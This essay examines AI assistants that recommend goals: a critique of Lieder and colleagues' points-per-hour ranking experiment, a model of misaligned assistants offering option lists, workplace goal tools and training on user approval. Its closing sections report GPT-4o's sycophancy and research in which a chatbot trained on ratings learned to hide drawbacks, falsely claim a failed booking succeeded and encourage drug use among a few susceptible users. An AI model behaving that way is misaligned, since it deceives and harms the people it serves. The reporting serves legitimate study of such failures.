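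The researchers also mention correcting systematic errors in the estimates and changing the criterion for choosing a goal, but don't say which criterion would be better. They suggest letting the user choose from several recommended goals, which could protect her autonomy but wouldn't change the ranking.

Ranking goals by value alone would always put the novel first, and she doesn't need software for that, since she entered the novel first herself. It would be more useful to compare plans for the whole month. With 40 free hours, she could renew her passport, prepare the talk and still spend 19 hours on the novel. The assistant could reserve those 19 hours first and use the ratio only to order the smaller jobs. It would then need an estimate of what 19 hours of progress on a novel is worth, which is also hard to make, but the smaller jobs could no longer take up the novel's hours.

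## What the points-per-hour assistant did to users' goals and motivation

Users rated the assistant's computed suggestions as less useful, interesting and far-sighted than goals the app had picked at random. Lieder and colleagues had predicted that the computed suggestions would score higher than other goals on all three counts. The low ratings are what we would expect if the ranking favoured quick errands, which users would find rather trivial. People also felt less motivated by a suggested goal than by one they had chosen themselves, but this happened with random suggestions too, so the ranking rule is unlikely to be the main reason.

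### How the experiment worked

The 259 participants, about four fifths of them women, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive computed suggestions, random suggestions from the participant's own list, or no assistant.

Everyone first listed the goals they were pursuing that week and rated the most important one. They also answered questions about how much they usually plan ahead. The two app groups then read instructions and had to pass a quiz on them before entering their goals. The app required at least five goals with at least two milestones each, along with estimates of value and time. Afterwards, the app users rated the goal that the app had recommended they put first. People without the app listed their goals for the following week and rated the one they considered most important.

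So without the app, the doctoral student might have rated her thesis chapter, because she thought it mattered most. With the computed suggestions, she might have rated renewing her passport. With random suggestions, she could have rated anything on her list, including the novel.

The ratings came from the Goal Characteristics Questionnaire, which Lieder's own laboratory had developed. *The Goal Characteristics (GC) questionnaire* (Iwama, Wirzberger and Lieder, 2019) gives sample statements from an early version. Agreeing with "This goal won't make a huge impact in the future" lowered a goal's score for long-term utility, and agreeing with "I know how to start working on this goal" raised its score for being actionable. The 2022 experiment combined such ratings into scores for usefulness, interest, attainability and structure. Structure means how well a goal fits into a person's hierarchy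 of larger and smaller goals, and the researchers used it to test whether the goals were far-sighted. It is a rough measure of that, since a far-sighted goal can have little to do with a person's other goals.

To measure motivation, the researchers asked how likely people were to pursue the goal, how motivated they felt and how strongly they wanted to prioritise it. They wrote these three questions themselves. *Development and Validation of the Goal Dimensions Questionnaire* reports that goal researchers have often written their own questions without checking that they measure what they are supposed to. Participants also rated their reasons for pursuing the goal and estimated how many hours they would spend on it in the next week. People in the app groups rated the app as well.

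Lieder and colleagues excluded the 7.3% of participants who failed an attention check, which left roughly 80 people in each group.

### The computed suggestions were worse than random ones

The percentages in this table are eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the difference between two groups accounts for. The last three rows give medians.

| Measure | Computed compared with random suggestions | Computed suggestions compared with self-chosen goals |
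|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Lower (2.7%) | Lower (6.7%) |
| Interest | Lower (1.9%) | Lower (3.0%) |
| Fit with other goals | Lower (2.4%) | Lower (2.0%) |
| Attainability | No significant difference (0.3%) | Higher (1.7%) |
| Motivation, out of 10 | 6.3 and 6, no significant difference | 6.3 and 8 |
| Self-concordance | Not reported | 2 and 4 |
| Hours planned for next week | Not reported | 2 and 8 |

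These are small to medium effects. An eta squared of 2.7% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.3, and 6.7% to a d of about 0.5.

The two app groups differed only in how the app chose the goal, so the points-per-hour rule must have caused any real difference in goal quality between them. An app that ignored the estimates of value and time would have served these users better.

Doing worse than random suggestions is less damning here than it sounds, because a random pick from these lists was not a bad one. Every list included the user's life goal. With five goals on the list, an app choosing among them with equal probability would recommend the life goal one time in five, while the points-per-hour rule would almost never recommend it. Recommending the life goal more often may explain some of the advantage of random suggestions.

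The best reason to think that the rule favoured quick goals is that it divided each goal's points by its hours. The app collected the value and duration of every goal, so the researchers could have compared the suggestions in the two groups, but they don't report these figures. They write that the computed suggestions were more actionable than the random ones, but their test doesn't support this. Attainability, which includes actionability, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.21).

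The researchers also looked at whether some kinds of people got more out of the assistant, and found that interest dropped less among people who do less short-term planning. They had made no prediction about this, so it may be a chance result.

### Satisfied users

Users rated their satisfaction with the computed suggestions at 0.61 on average on a scale from −3 to 3, significantly above zero. Their median rating of the whole experience was 1.5 on a scale from −5 to 5. A company that tested only the finished app would probably have concluded that it worked.

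But users of the random version rated their satisfaction with its suggestions at 0.57, which is practically the same. This is partly because the suggestions came from lists the users had written themselves. If the student has entered five goals she cares about to some degree, the app can't suggest anything she would find absurd.

People also tend to think well of a system when they believe that an AI is helping them. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles and told some of them that an AI would adapt the difficulty to suit them. Nobody actually received any help. People who believed the AI was helping expected to do better, and they still expected this after solving the puzzles. In the second experiment, 100 people tried both conditions and rated their own performance higher with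 the supposed AI, but their error rates did not differ significantly. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) found that people kept such positive expectations of a sham AI even when the experimenters described it negatively.

The goal-setting app displayed the message "Please wait while our AI computes its suggestions" as it worked. Lieder and colleagues call the random version a placebo, and its users presumably saw the same message. High satisfaction is therefore very weak evidence that an assistant gives good advice. Without the random group, the researchers would have had only the comparison with self-chosen goals, and they could easily have attributed the low ratings there to people's fondness for their own choices.

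Users of the computed version reported less positive and more negative emotion than users of the random version, and were less willing to use the app again (p = 0.02). Their average intention to use it was only 2.7 out of 7. The reason is unclear, since both groups were equally satisfied with the suggestions. Users of the computed version may have found the suggestions reasonable but unnecessary, as the student might if the app suggested renewing her passport. Users of both versions did say that they could achieve the suggested goals without a to-do list app.

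### Lower motivation with either version

People without the app rated their motivation for their chosen goal at a median of 8 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the computed suggestions and 6 for the random ones. The difference between 8 and 6.3 is large, equivalent to a d of about 1. Lieder and colleagues don't report a test comparing random suggestions with self-chosen goals, but the random suggestions very likely motivated people less than self-chosen goals too, since their median was the lowest.

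A bad ranking rule can explain why the computed suggestions were less useful than random ones, but not why random suggestions also motivated people less than self-chosen goals. A better algorithm might therefore suggest better goals that still motivate people less than their own.

People found the computed suggestions less useful and less interesting than the random ones but felt just as motivated to pursue them, which is a little strange. Perhaps where a goal comes from affects motivation more than how good it is. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. With about 82 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.44. The differences in quality were only around 0.3, so it could easily have missed a drop in motivation of the same size.

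Self-concordance was also lower for the computed suggestions than for self-chosen goals, with medians of 2 and 4, though the gap was smaller than for motivation. Researchers usually calculate this score by subtracting a person's ratings of guilt and outside pressure from her ratings of interest and identification with the goal. The self-concordance model, which Sezer et al. (2024) describe, links a high score to attaining the goal and to greater well-being afterwards.

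For comparison, the World Database of Happiness lists a sample of 533 university students in the United States and Singapore whose ratings of goals they had come up with themselves averaged 2.65 (SD = 2.81). If the two studies used similar scales, a score of 2 is close to what students report for their own goals, so the computed suggestions didn't feel especially alien. The effect Lieder and colleagues report is also modest, equivalent to a d of about 0.4. They don't give the self-concordance of the random suggestions, so we can't tell whether the ranking rule contributed to this gap.

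The difference in planned hours is probably the least informative result, though it looks the most dramatic. People planned to spend a median of 8 hours in the next week on a self-chosen goal and 2 hours on a computed suggestion (the averages were 16.2 and 3.5 hours). But an app that picks goals because they are quick will suggest goals that need few hours. The student who plans to spend one hour renewing her passport may be fully committed to it, because it only takes an hour. The paper doesn't report planned hours for the random group, which would have helped because random selection doesn't favour short goals.

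Planned hours are also only an intention. Yang, Li and Liu (2025) combined 92 studies of exercise in *Inconsistency between words and deeds* and found a correlation of 0.41 between intentions and behaviour, so intentions accounted for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. Meta-analyses cited in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* suggest that roughly half of the people who intend to adopt a healthy behaviour don't follow through. Conner and Norman (2022) point out in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* that strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones. A drop in motivation from 8 to 6.3 could therefore affect what people do, but the experiment ended before anyone had a chance to act.

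### Did the source of the goal lower motivation?

Lieder and colleagues see the motivation gap as support for self-determination theory's claim that people are more motivated by goals they choose for themselves. The claim may be right, but their experiment can't show it because the self-chosen goals had an unfair advantage.

People without the app named the most important goal on their list and then rated it, while people with the random version rated an arbitrary goal from a list of at least five. The student's top goal will usually motivate her more than her third or fourth, whoever suggests it.

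The size of this selection effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose a person's motivation for each of her five goals is drawn at random from a bell curve, and she names the most motivating one as the most important. On average, her motivation for that goal will be about 1.16 standard deviations higher than for a goal picked at random from the five. The gap in motivation between self-chosen goals and computed suggestions was about 1 standard deviation. The real effect of selection must be smaller than 1.16, because some people are more motivated than others about everything, and because the most important goal isn't always the most motivating. Even so, selection could account for most of the gap even if users lost no autonomy.

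The requirement to enter five goals may have made this worse. Someone with three goals in mind had to think of two more, and the app could then recommend one of those. Users of the two app versions said they would have preferred fewer goals, which fits this explanation.

The groups also set goals for different periods, the next month for people with the app and the next week for people without it. Everyone then estimated how many hours they would spend on the goal in the next week. A goal for the month can wait a week or two, so people with the app had less reason to plan many hours for that first week. This also makes the difference in hours harder to interpret.

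Using the app also took more effort. The app groups' session lasted about 30 minutes, including the instructions and the quiz, compared with about 15 minutes for people without the app. After estimating how long ten or more milestones would take, some users may have been too tired or annoyed to feel motivated.

These problems apply equally to both versions of the app, so they don't affect the comparison between them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the ranking rule than about whether people resist goals from software.

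The researchers could have isolated the effect of the source by asking everyone to enter their goals in the app and pick a favourite, then telling a random half that the AI had independently recommended the same goal. Both groups would have rated their own top goal after the same amount of work, so any difference in motivation would have come from the recommendation. It is also worthwhile to compare an unwelcome suggestion with a self-chosen goal, since real assistants will sometimes recommend goals other than the user's favourite. However, that comparison measures several effects at once.

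### Weaknesses in the statistics

The paper appeared as a poster contribution by Lieder and colleagues at a German conference on human–computer interaction, and it is only six pages long. Several numbers in it don't agree with each other:

- The test showing that computed suggestions were more attainable than self-chosen goals has an F of 0.98 and a p-value of 0.0078. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a value of 0.98 would give a p-value of about 0.32. The p-value would fit an F of about 7, so the 0.98 is probably a misprint.
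- The average rating of the app's usefulness is 4.7 out of 7 in the text and 4.3 in the table.
- The effect size for planned hours is printed as −0.050, but the test statistic implies about −0.50.

These look like careless errors, and correcting them wouldn't change any conclusion. The tests of quality have a potentially more serious problem. A test's degrees of freedom should be slightly smaller than the number of independent observations. The two app groups contained about 164 people after exclusions, but the tests comparing their goals have 323 to 651 degrees of freedom.

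The extra observations probably came from the questionnaire. The usefulness score combined two subscales and the interest score combined four. With 164 people, that makes 328 and 656 ratings, close to the degrees of freedom for these two tests (323 and 651). But the student's answers to two questions about the same goal are not independent. If she thinks renewing her passport is unimportant, she will probably give it low ratings on both. Lieder and colleagues don't explain how their analysis dealt with this. If it treated every rating as independent, the p-values are too small.

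In the worst case, each person gives the same answer on every subscale, so the additional ratings contain no new information. The F values for usefulness and for fit with other goals should then be about half as large, and the one for interest a quarter as large. This is what happens to the comparisons between computed and random suggestions:

| Measure | Reported p-value | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
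| Usefulness | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Interest | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Fit with other goals | 0.003 | 0.04 |

The true values should lie somewhere in between, since people don't answer every question identically. The finding that the ranking did worse than chance is therefore less certain than it seems. It probably still holds, because all three results point the same way and are what we would expect from a rule that favours short goals. The result for willingness to use the app again is more doubtful, because the same correction would raise its p-value from 0.02 to about 0.1.

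### Could the users have been wrong?

Lieder and colleagues call the algorithm "actively harmful" in their abstract but are more cautious in their discussion. They allow that the suggestions may have been good and that people's intuitions may be biased against objectively good goals. A bias against dull but worthwhile goals could explain why people rated random suggestions higher than the algorithm's. The researchers point out that a preference for one's own choices can't explain this, since neither version let people choose.

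People do misjudge their goals. A student may put off a dental appointment for a year and be very glad when she goes. If the assistant had recommended it, she would probably have rated it low for interest, and perhaps for long-term impact.

This defence works badly for this assistant, however, because its only information about the goals was the values and times that users had typed in. If people can't judge the value of their goals, those estimates were wrong, and the errors carried over into the ranking. An algorithm can still combine people's estimates better than they can themselves, but dividing points by hours was a poor way to do so if the aim was to find important long-term goals.

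A better argument for the assistant is that the questionnaire measured how useful people found a goal, while the ranking was closer to a recommendation of what to do first. Some people who gave low ratings may therefore have agreed with the order. But the app was supposed to choose a priority for the month.

There is some evidence that the ratings are meaningful. Iwama, Weber and colleagues (2021) report in *Development and Validation of a Goal Characteristics Questionnaire* that the questionnaire's scores help explain goal commitment and well-being beyond what other measures explain. This support is modest because it comes from the laboratory that developed the questionnaire. Also, all 590 participants in the 2019 development study rated goals they had come up with themselves, and people may use the same scales differently for a goal that software suggested.

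Overall, the users' ratings are more credible than the idea that the assistant knew better than they did. But the ratings show only what people thought of a goal within minutes of receiving it. Lieder and colleagues didn't ask why people found a suggestion helpful or unhelpful, and they suggest that future studies also measure effects on productivity.

A follow-up would have been feasible, since González Cruz, Prentice and Lieder had already surveyed users of a goal-setting chatbot one week and one month after a planning session. They found no overall effect of the session on goal-related outcomes, though an exploratory analysis suggested that it helped people make progress on goals they didn't know how to start. Researchers could ask users of the ranking assistant several months later which goals they wished they had worked on first, rather than count completed goals.

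## Letting the user choose from several suggestions

After their ranking rule failed, Lieder and colleagues proposed asking users whether they wanted to prioritise the top suggestion or pick one of the others. This could help motivation, because users would have some say in the goal. It's less obvious that having a choice would protect them from an assistant with the wrong objective, since a student given three bad suggestions can only pick the least bad.

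Choosing from a list lets people correct some of an assistant's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) proves in a mathematical model that, under certain conditions, people even do better with an assistant whose preferences differ from their own than with one that shares them. Most of these conditions are hard to meet when the options are personal goals.

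### How a misaligned assistant can help

In the model, an algorithm ranks a set of options and shows the user only the top few, and she picks her favorite. Google Maps does roughly this when it offers a driver two or three routes.

The model separates two kinds of error, noise and misalignment. A user is noisy if she has a true order of preference but sometimes misjudges it. An algorithm is misaligned with her if its true order differs from hers. An algorithm can also be noisy, so it can make mistakes even when it is aligned.

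Suppose the doctoral student has three possible goals for the month: finish a thesis chapter, write a book review for a journal, or reorganise her references. Only the chapter is worth anything to her. When she thinks about all three, she puts the chapter first 90% of the time, but talks herself into the book review the other 10%. She never prefers the references to the chapter.

An aligned assistant that shows her its top two goals offers the chapter and the book review. She still confuses these two 10% of the time, so the assistant hasn't helped. A misaligned assistant that overrates the references offers the chapter and the references, and she picks the chapter every time. The numbers come from Song and colleagues' example about driving routes.

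The main theorem generalises this. Take two options, where the user prefers the first to the second. Compare an algorithm that ranks them in her order with one that is identical except that it swaps them. Song and colleagues prove that:

- if both options are worthless to her, she does better with the swapped version
- if the first option is her most valuable one and the second is worth less, she does worse with the swapped version

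The swap makes the list less likely to include the first option and more likely to include the second, which she finds easier to reject. This raises her chance of picking each option except the first, so she loses nothing if the first was worthless.

The proof assumes that the user picks only from the list and ignores the order in which the options appear. It also assumes that her errors are independent of the algorithm's, and that she and the algorithm are each more likely than not to rank any two options correctly by their own preferences.

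### How much a list helps

The driving example has an algorithm that makes no random errors. To see what happens when both sides are noisy, we can use the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Song and colleagues also use. It gives a ranking π the probability

P(π) = exp(−φ · d) / Z

Here, d is the number of pairs that π puts in the wrong order, φ is the ranker's accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is about 0.69, each additional pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability.

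With that accuracy, the student picks the chapter 57% of the time without an assistant. The table shows her chances of picking it with assistants that have the same accuracy but different preferences. These figures are calculations from the model, not data from real users.

| Assistant's true order of preference | She follows its top suggestion | She picks from its top two |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter, review, references (aligned) | 57% | 60% |
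| Chapter, references, review | 57% | 63% |
| References, chapter, review | 29% | 53% |
| Review, chapter, references | 29% | 49% |
| References, review, chapter | 14% | 31% |
| Review, references, chapter | 14% | 30% |

In every row, she does better by choosing from two suggestions than by following the first. Having the choice helps a lot if the assistant's objective is wrong and she would otherwise obey it. When the assistant tends to put the chapter last, offering two suggestions roughly doubles her chance of working on it, but she would still be much better off without the assistant.

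The benefit of the right kind of misalignment is also small. She gains 3 percentage points from swapping the two worthless goals but loses about 30 from moving the chapter to the bottom. A designer who isn't sure which goals are worthless to a user shouldn't misalign an assistant on purpose.

Song and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where each option has some value to the user. Misalignment can still help if one option is far more valuable than the two that the algorithm swaps, the user is reasonably accurate, and the swapped options are clearly separated in her ranking. In one of their examples, the best option is worth 100 and the others 2, 1 and 1. Misalignment hurts if the user's choices are very noisy or if the swapped options are nearly as good as her best one. Personal goals often resemble the second case. A student choosing between her thesis and a job application may value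 both highly and have little idea which matters more.

For the simplest case, where only one option has value, the theorem also gives the ideal algorithm. It ranks the user's best option first and all the others in reverse order, so that the best option appears next to ones she would never choose. But if the designer knew her best goal for certain, the assistant could recommend only that goal. A list makes more sense when the assistant is unsure, when it serves people with different preferences, or when people value having a choice for its own sake.

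### Lists without the best goal

The user in the model can only choose from the list. Real people can choose other goals, but they may not think to do so, and many use an assistant because they have too many goals to compare.

Ranking by points per hour makes this problem severe. Suppose the student enters a novel, a conference talk and ten one-hour errands. If every errand scores higher than the talk and the novel, as renewing her passport did, the top ten suggestions will all be errands, and she would have to see all twelve goals to be sure of finding the novel. The prototype avoided this problem by showing all of a user's goals. But in the model, choosing from a complete list is the same as choosing without an assistant, so the remedy would protect her only by letting her ignore the ranking.

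A better list would reserve a place for a goal that the ranking rule would leave out. The prototype already asked users for their most important life goal, so it could have shown that goal next to the two with the most points per hour. The student could still choose not to work on her novel, but she would have to do so deliberately.

An assistant that shows the same list to many people has a harder task. Song and colleagues prove that, if each person values only their favourite option, everyone benefits from a list that includes each person's favourite and leaves out at least one other option. Such a list might work for choosing a route, but people's most important goals are too varied to fit on one screen.

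People who know what they want have the least to gain from a short list. Song and colleagues simulated this using about 5,000 people's rankings of five kinds of sushi, with menus that could show only three and random errors added to the diners' choices. Once the simulated diners chose accurately enough, making them more accurate reduced the number who benefited from any of the menus. A student who is sure of an unusual ambition is like a diner whose favourite isn't on the menu.

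### Users who follow the order of the list

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the order of a list almost certainly influences people in practice. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) studied this in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, using an earlier version of the model in which the human and the algorithm have the same true preferences. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, showing the human two options gives her a better chance of finding the best one than she or the algorithm would have alone. But if the algorithm's order shifts her own judgement, the result reverses and the two together do strictly worse.

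In the example with three goals, an aligned assistant that shows two of them raises the student's chance of picking the chapter from 57% to 60%. If she is completely anchored, treating the assistant's order as correct and making her usual errors around it, her chance falls to 48%, lower than if she had chosen alone. With an assistant that ranks the chapter last, anchoring lowers her chance from about 30% to 19%.

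Real users are probably somewhere between these extremes. But the prototype gave them good reasons to anchor, because it ranked the suggestions and labeled them as computed by an AI. Shuffling the suggestions and leaving out the scores would make the user's choice a better check on the assistant, but it would also hide useful information whenever the ranking is good.

### Users and assistants with the same bias

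A list is most useful when the user can spot the assistant's mistakes, which is harder if she tends to make the same ones. Some people prefer small tasks even when this is inefficient. Such a user may be more likely to rank two goals in the wrong order than in the right one, in which case the theorem no longer applies. If she chooses from three errands and a novel, she may well pick an errand even when the novel is the better goal.

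Errors in users' own estimates also carried over into the prototype's ranking. If the student underrates the novel when she enters its value, she may underrate it again when she chooses from the list. Her errors and the assistant's are then correlated, but the model assumes they are independent. An assistant could avoid this by using other information, such as what people with similar goals later said they regretted neglecting.

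Offering a choice, like giving a persuasive explanation, could raise commitment to a bad goal. If choosing one of three errands makes the student feel that the errand is her own goal, she may be more likely to do it than if the app had told her to.

### Do people want to be asked?

People seem to care whether an AI asks before it acts. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) studies AI agents that do useful work without an explicit request, and distinguishes three depths of intervention. An agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or carry out the action without asking.

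The researchers asked 30 students and professionals to imagine being the user in a series of scenarios and choose between two agents. One scenario involved booking a 15-minute slot to review language lessons. When both agents produced equally good content, participants chose the one that respected the user's preferred depth of intervention in 88.3% of comparisons.

Some comparisons made participants choose between an agent that did complete work and one that followed the user's instructions about asking for approval. When the user had asked to approve every action, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that asked first but left something out, over the one that did complete work without asking. When the user had told the agent to go ahead on its own, only 15.0% of choices went to the agent that did so but left something out, and the rest went to the one that did complete work but asked anyway.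 Participants minded an unnecessary question much less than an unauthorised action, which is a reason for an assistant to suggest a goal by default instead of adding it to someone's plan.

Participants also read simulated logs of a week with an agent and rated their trust on a five-point scale. The agent's work was correct throughout, but trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent switched from the preferred depth to the wrong one, and rose by only 1.27 when it switched back. Trust also fell when the agent repeatedly asked for approval that the user had waived.

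The 88.3% figure measures preference, not motivation or results. Nobody in the study had to pursue a goal, and the tasks were things like grocery shopping and rescheduling deliveries. The scenarios also stated what the user wanted, so participants were mostly choosing an agent that had followed instructions over one that hadn't, which makes the result unsurprising. Participants' own preferences made little difference. They chose the agent that kept to the stated depth in 85.7% of comparisons when they shared the imaginary user's preference and 90.6% when they didn't.

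The study also doesn't show how many suggestions to offer, since suggesting one goal counts as the same depth of intervention as suggesting five. Its more practical finding may be that current agents are bad at judging how deeply to intervene. In simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preferred depth 52.4% of the time, and the other models did so between 39% and 51% of the time.

### One suggestion or several

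No published experiment appears to have compared a single suggested goal with a list from the same assistant. One goal-setting chatbot offered three examples at each step, but its designers didn't test it against a version that offered one. The case for lists therefore rests on mathematical models and on what people say they prefer.

An experiment would need to vary the quality of the suggestions as well as their number. As in the 2022 experiment, it would also need a control group that receives random suggestions.

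Researchers could adapt the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026) to test whether people reject bad suggestions. Students accepted or rejected each of eight AI suggestions for improving their written proposals. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. Half of the 130 students in the main comparison also had to justify every decision in writing.

Planting a flawed suggestion among personal goals is harder, because an experimenter can't tell which goals are unimportant to someone. But researchers could ask people to rank their own goals a week in advance, then check whether they pick their top goal less often from the assistant's list than when they choose without it.

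## Assistants that serve an employer, user ratings or engagement

The points-per-hour assistant chose goals badly, but its only purpose was to help its user. Commercial assistants usually have other purposes too. An employer pays for software that suggests goals to its staff, and a company that runs a chatbot wants people to like the chatbot and keep using it.

### Goal generators at work

Several companies that sell performance-management software now offer AI help with goals. Betterworks' *Goal AI Assist* describes a tool that gives an employee a list of business goals, development goals and goals based on her past, each with an explanation that refers to the data behind it. BambooHR's *AI-Powered Goal Creation and Personalized Goal Suggestions* describes a tool that shows her up to three suggestions before she asks for any, and can turn a rough idea into a finished goal with a due date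 and milestones. PerformYard's *Using the Goal Quality Coach* describes a more limited tool, which criticises a goal the employee has drafted.

| Company | What the AI draws on | What counts as a good goal | What the employee decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betterworks | Her data from all parts of the software, job title, department | Unspecified "best practices" | Which suggestions to keep |
| BambooHR | One-to-one meetings, assessments, feedback, job title | SMART | Which suggestion to use and how to edit it |
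| PerformYard | Her draft, her role, information about the company | SMART, a general checklist or the employer's own guidance | Whether to apply each rewrite |

Suppose the doctoral student takes a job at a software company and hopes to move into its research group, but hasn't told her manager. Her reviews mention late reports. An assistant that draws on records of her meetings and reviews will probably suggest that she hand in every report on time. This may be good advice, and it saves her from having to write a goal from scratch. But the records mostly contain what her manager has noticed or asked about, so the assistant's suggestions will tend to reflect what the company already wants from her.

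The employer also influences what counts as a good goal. In PerformYard, an administrator at the customer's company picks the standard for goals. BambooHR's software automatically tags goals to the company's core values, and Betterworks' *Goal Quality Assistant* describes a tool that scores a goal's wording as the employee types. Such scores measure how well a goal is formulated and can miss things that matter a great deal to the employee. PerformYard warns that its coach has no access to an employee's workload, number of existing goals or past performance. It could therefore approve her twelfth goal for the quarter as readily as her first, even if the twelfth means she has to work late.

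An employer has a legitimate interest in its employees' goals, since it pays for their time and has to coordinate their work. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that an organisation needs its members' goals to be sufficiently aligned with its own, and with each other where they overlap. If a salesperson aims to sign fifty small customers while the support team aims to halve the number of accounts, their goals conflict even if both are SMART. The classical evidence on assigned goals applies more directly to goals at work than to personal goals.

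Development goals are more awkward because they are supposed to benefit the employee. The tool might suggest that an employee "lead the reporting project" to help her grow, but mainly because nobody else wants the job. If it cites her last review as the reason, she can see where the idea came from but still can't tell who benefits from it.

Betterworks encourages employees to give each suggestion a thumbs up or thumbs down to help improve future suggestions. According to its documentation, the ratings don't train the model; staff use them to see whether the output is helpful and to improve the prompts, the written instructions given to the model. This is fairly safe, since a person has to interpret the ratings before anything changes. But an employee can rate a goal before she has done any work on it, and if her bonus depends on reaching her goals, she has a reason to prefer easy ones.

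### Training on approval

A chatbot company can also use ratings as a reward in training. The model writes replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The company is then using approval, such as a thumbs up or a heart, as a proxy for whether the reply helped.

Suppose the student writes that she wants to abandon her thesis and finish her novel by Christmas. A candid reply would be to ask how she would pay the rent, and a flattering one would be to call the plan brave. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality, and the flattering one scores 0.6. However, 50% of users would give the candid reply a thumbs up, compared with 90% for the flattering one. If the company adds ratings to the reward with a weight of w, the candid reply gets a reward of 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering reply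 therefore gets the higher reward when w is greater than 0.5, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users). Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, realised by Sunday that something was wrong and began withdrawing it on Monday.

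Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. OpenAI was therefore misled by relying on user approval both as a reward in training and as a check on the result. The company has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

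The case doesn't show how much of the damage came from ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained two versions of a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, giving the reactions moderate weight in one and heavy weight in the other. They randomly assigned real users to one of these or to a version without the extra reward, and each version received at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but the version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often send a heart when they say goodbye. Approval and engagement can evidently conflict, since ending conversations early reduces the time people spend with a chatbot.

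In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

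In another setting, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying, but it learned to get better ratings by talking users out of the trip they had come to book, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

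The harm can also be limited to very few people. The researchers set up therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged things like drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

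Williams and colleagues deliberately created users whose ratings rewarded bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the smoking scenario was unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what training on bad ratings can produce, but not how common such ratings are. The result with 2% of users makes this limitation less reassuring, since some real users surely reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something stupid.

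### Engagement and what people say they want

Engagement is what people do with a product, such as clicking, replying, spending time on it and returning. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users wanted the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

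Users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. They also judged the people who wrote the algorithm's political tweets to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological timeline. By that measure alone, the ranking was a success, and Twitter could not have learned from it that users liked the algorithm's political tweets less.

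These differences in preference are small, and the overall difference favours the algorithm. The audit is decent evidence that engagement can be a bad guide to what users want from one kind of content while working tolerably well on average. It covers a single moment for each user, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's American users overall.

Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly 20 tweets for each participant by the participant's answers about what they wanted. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Participants also gave only a quick yes or no after each tweet, which involves little reflection, so the study only partly shows what people would want if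 they thought about it.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) identified the basic human values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users and analysed how these values related to how the algorithm promoted posts. As the title indicates, they attribute the mismatch between the feeds and users' stated values to conflicts between values in engagement itself.

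An assistant that recommended goals to increase engagement would be biased toward goals that bring people back to the app. It would tend to favor writing in a journal every evening, which gives someone a reason to open the app 365 times a year, over making a will, which takes an afternoon and gives them no reason to return afterward.

### Steering in real conversations

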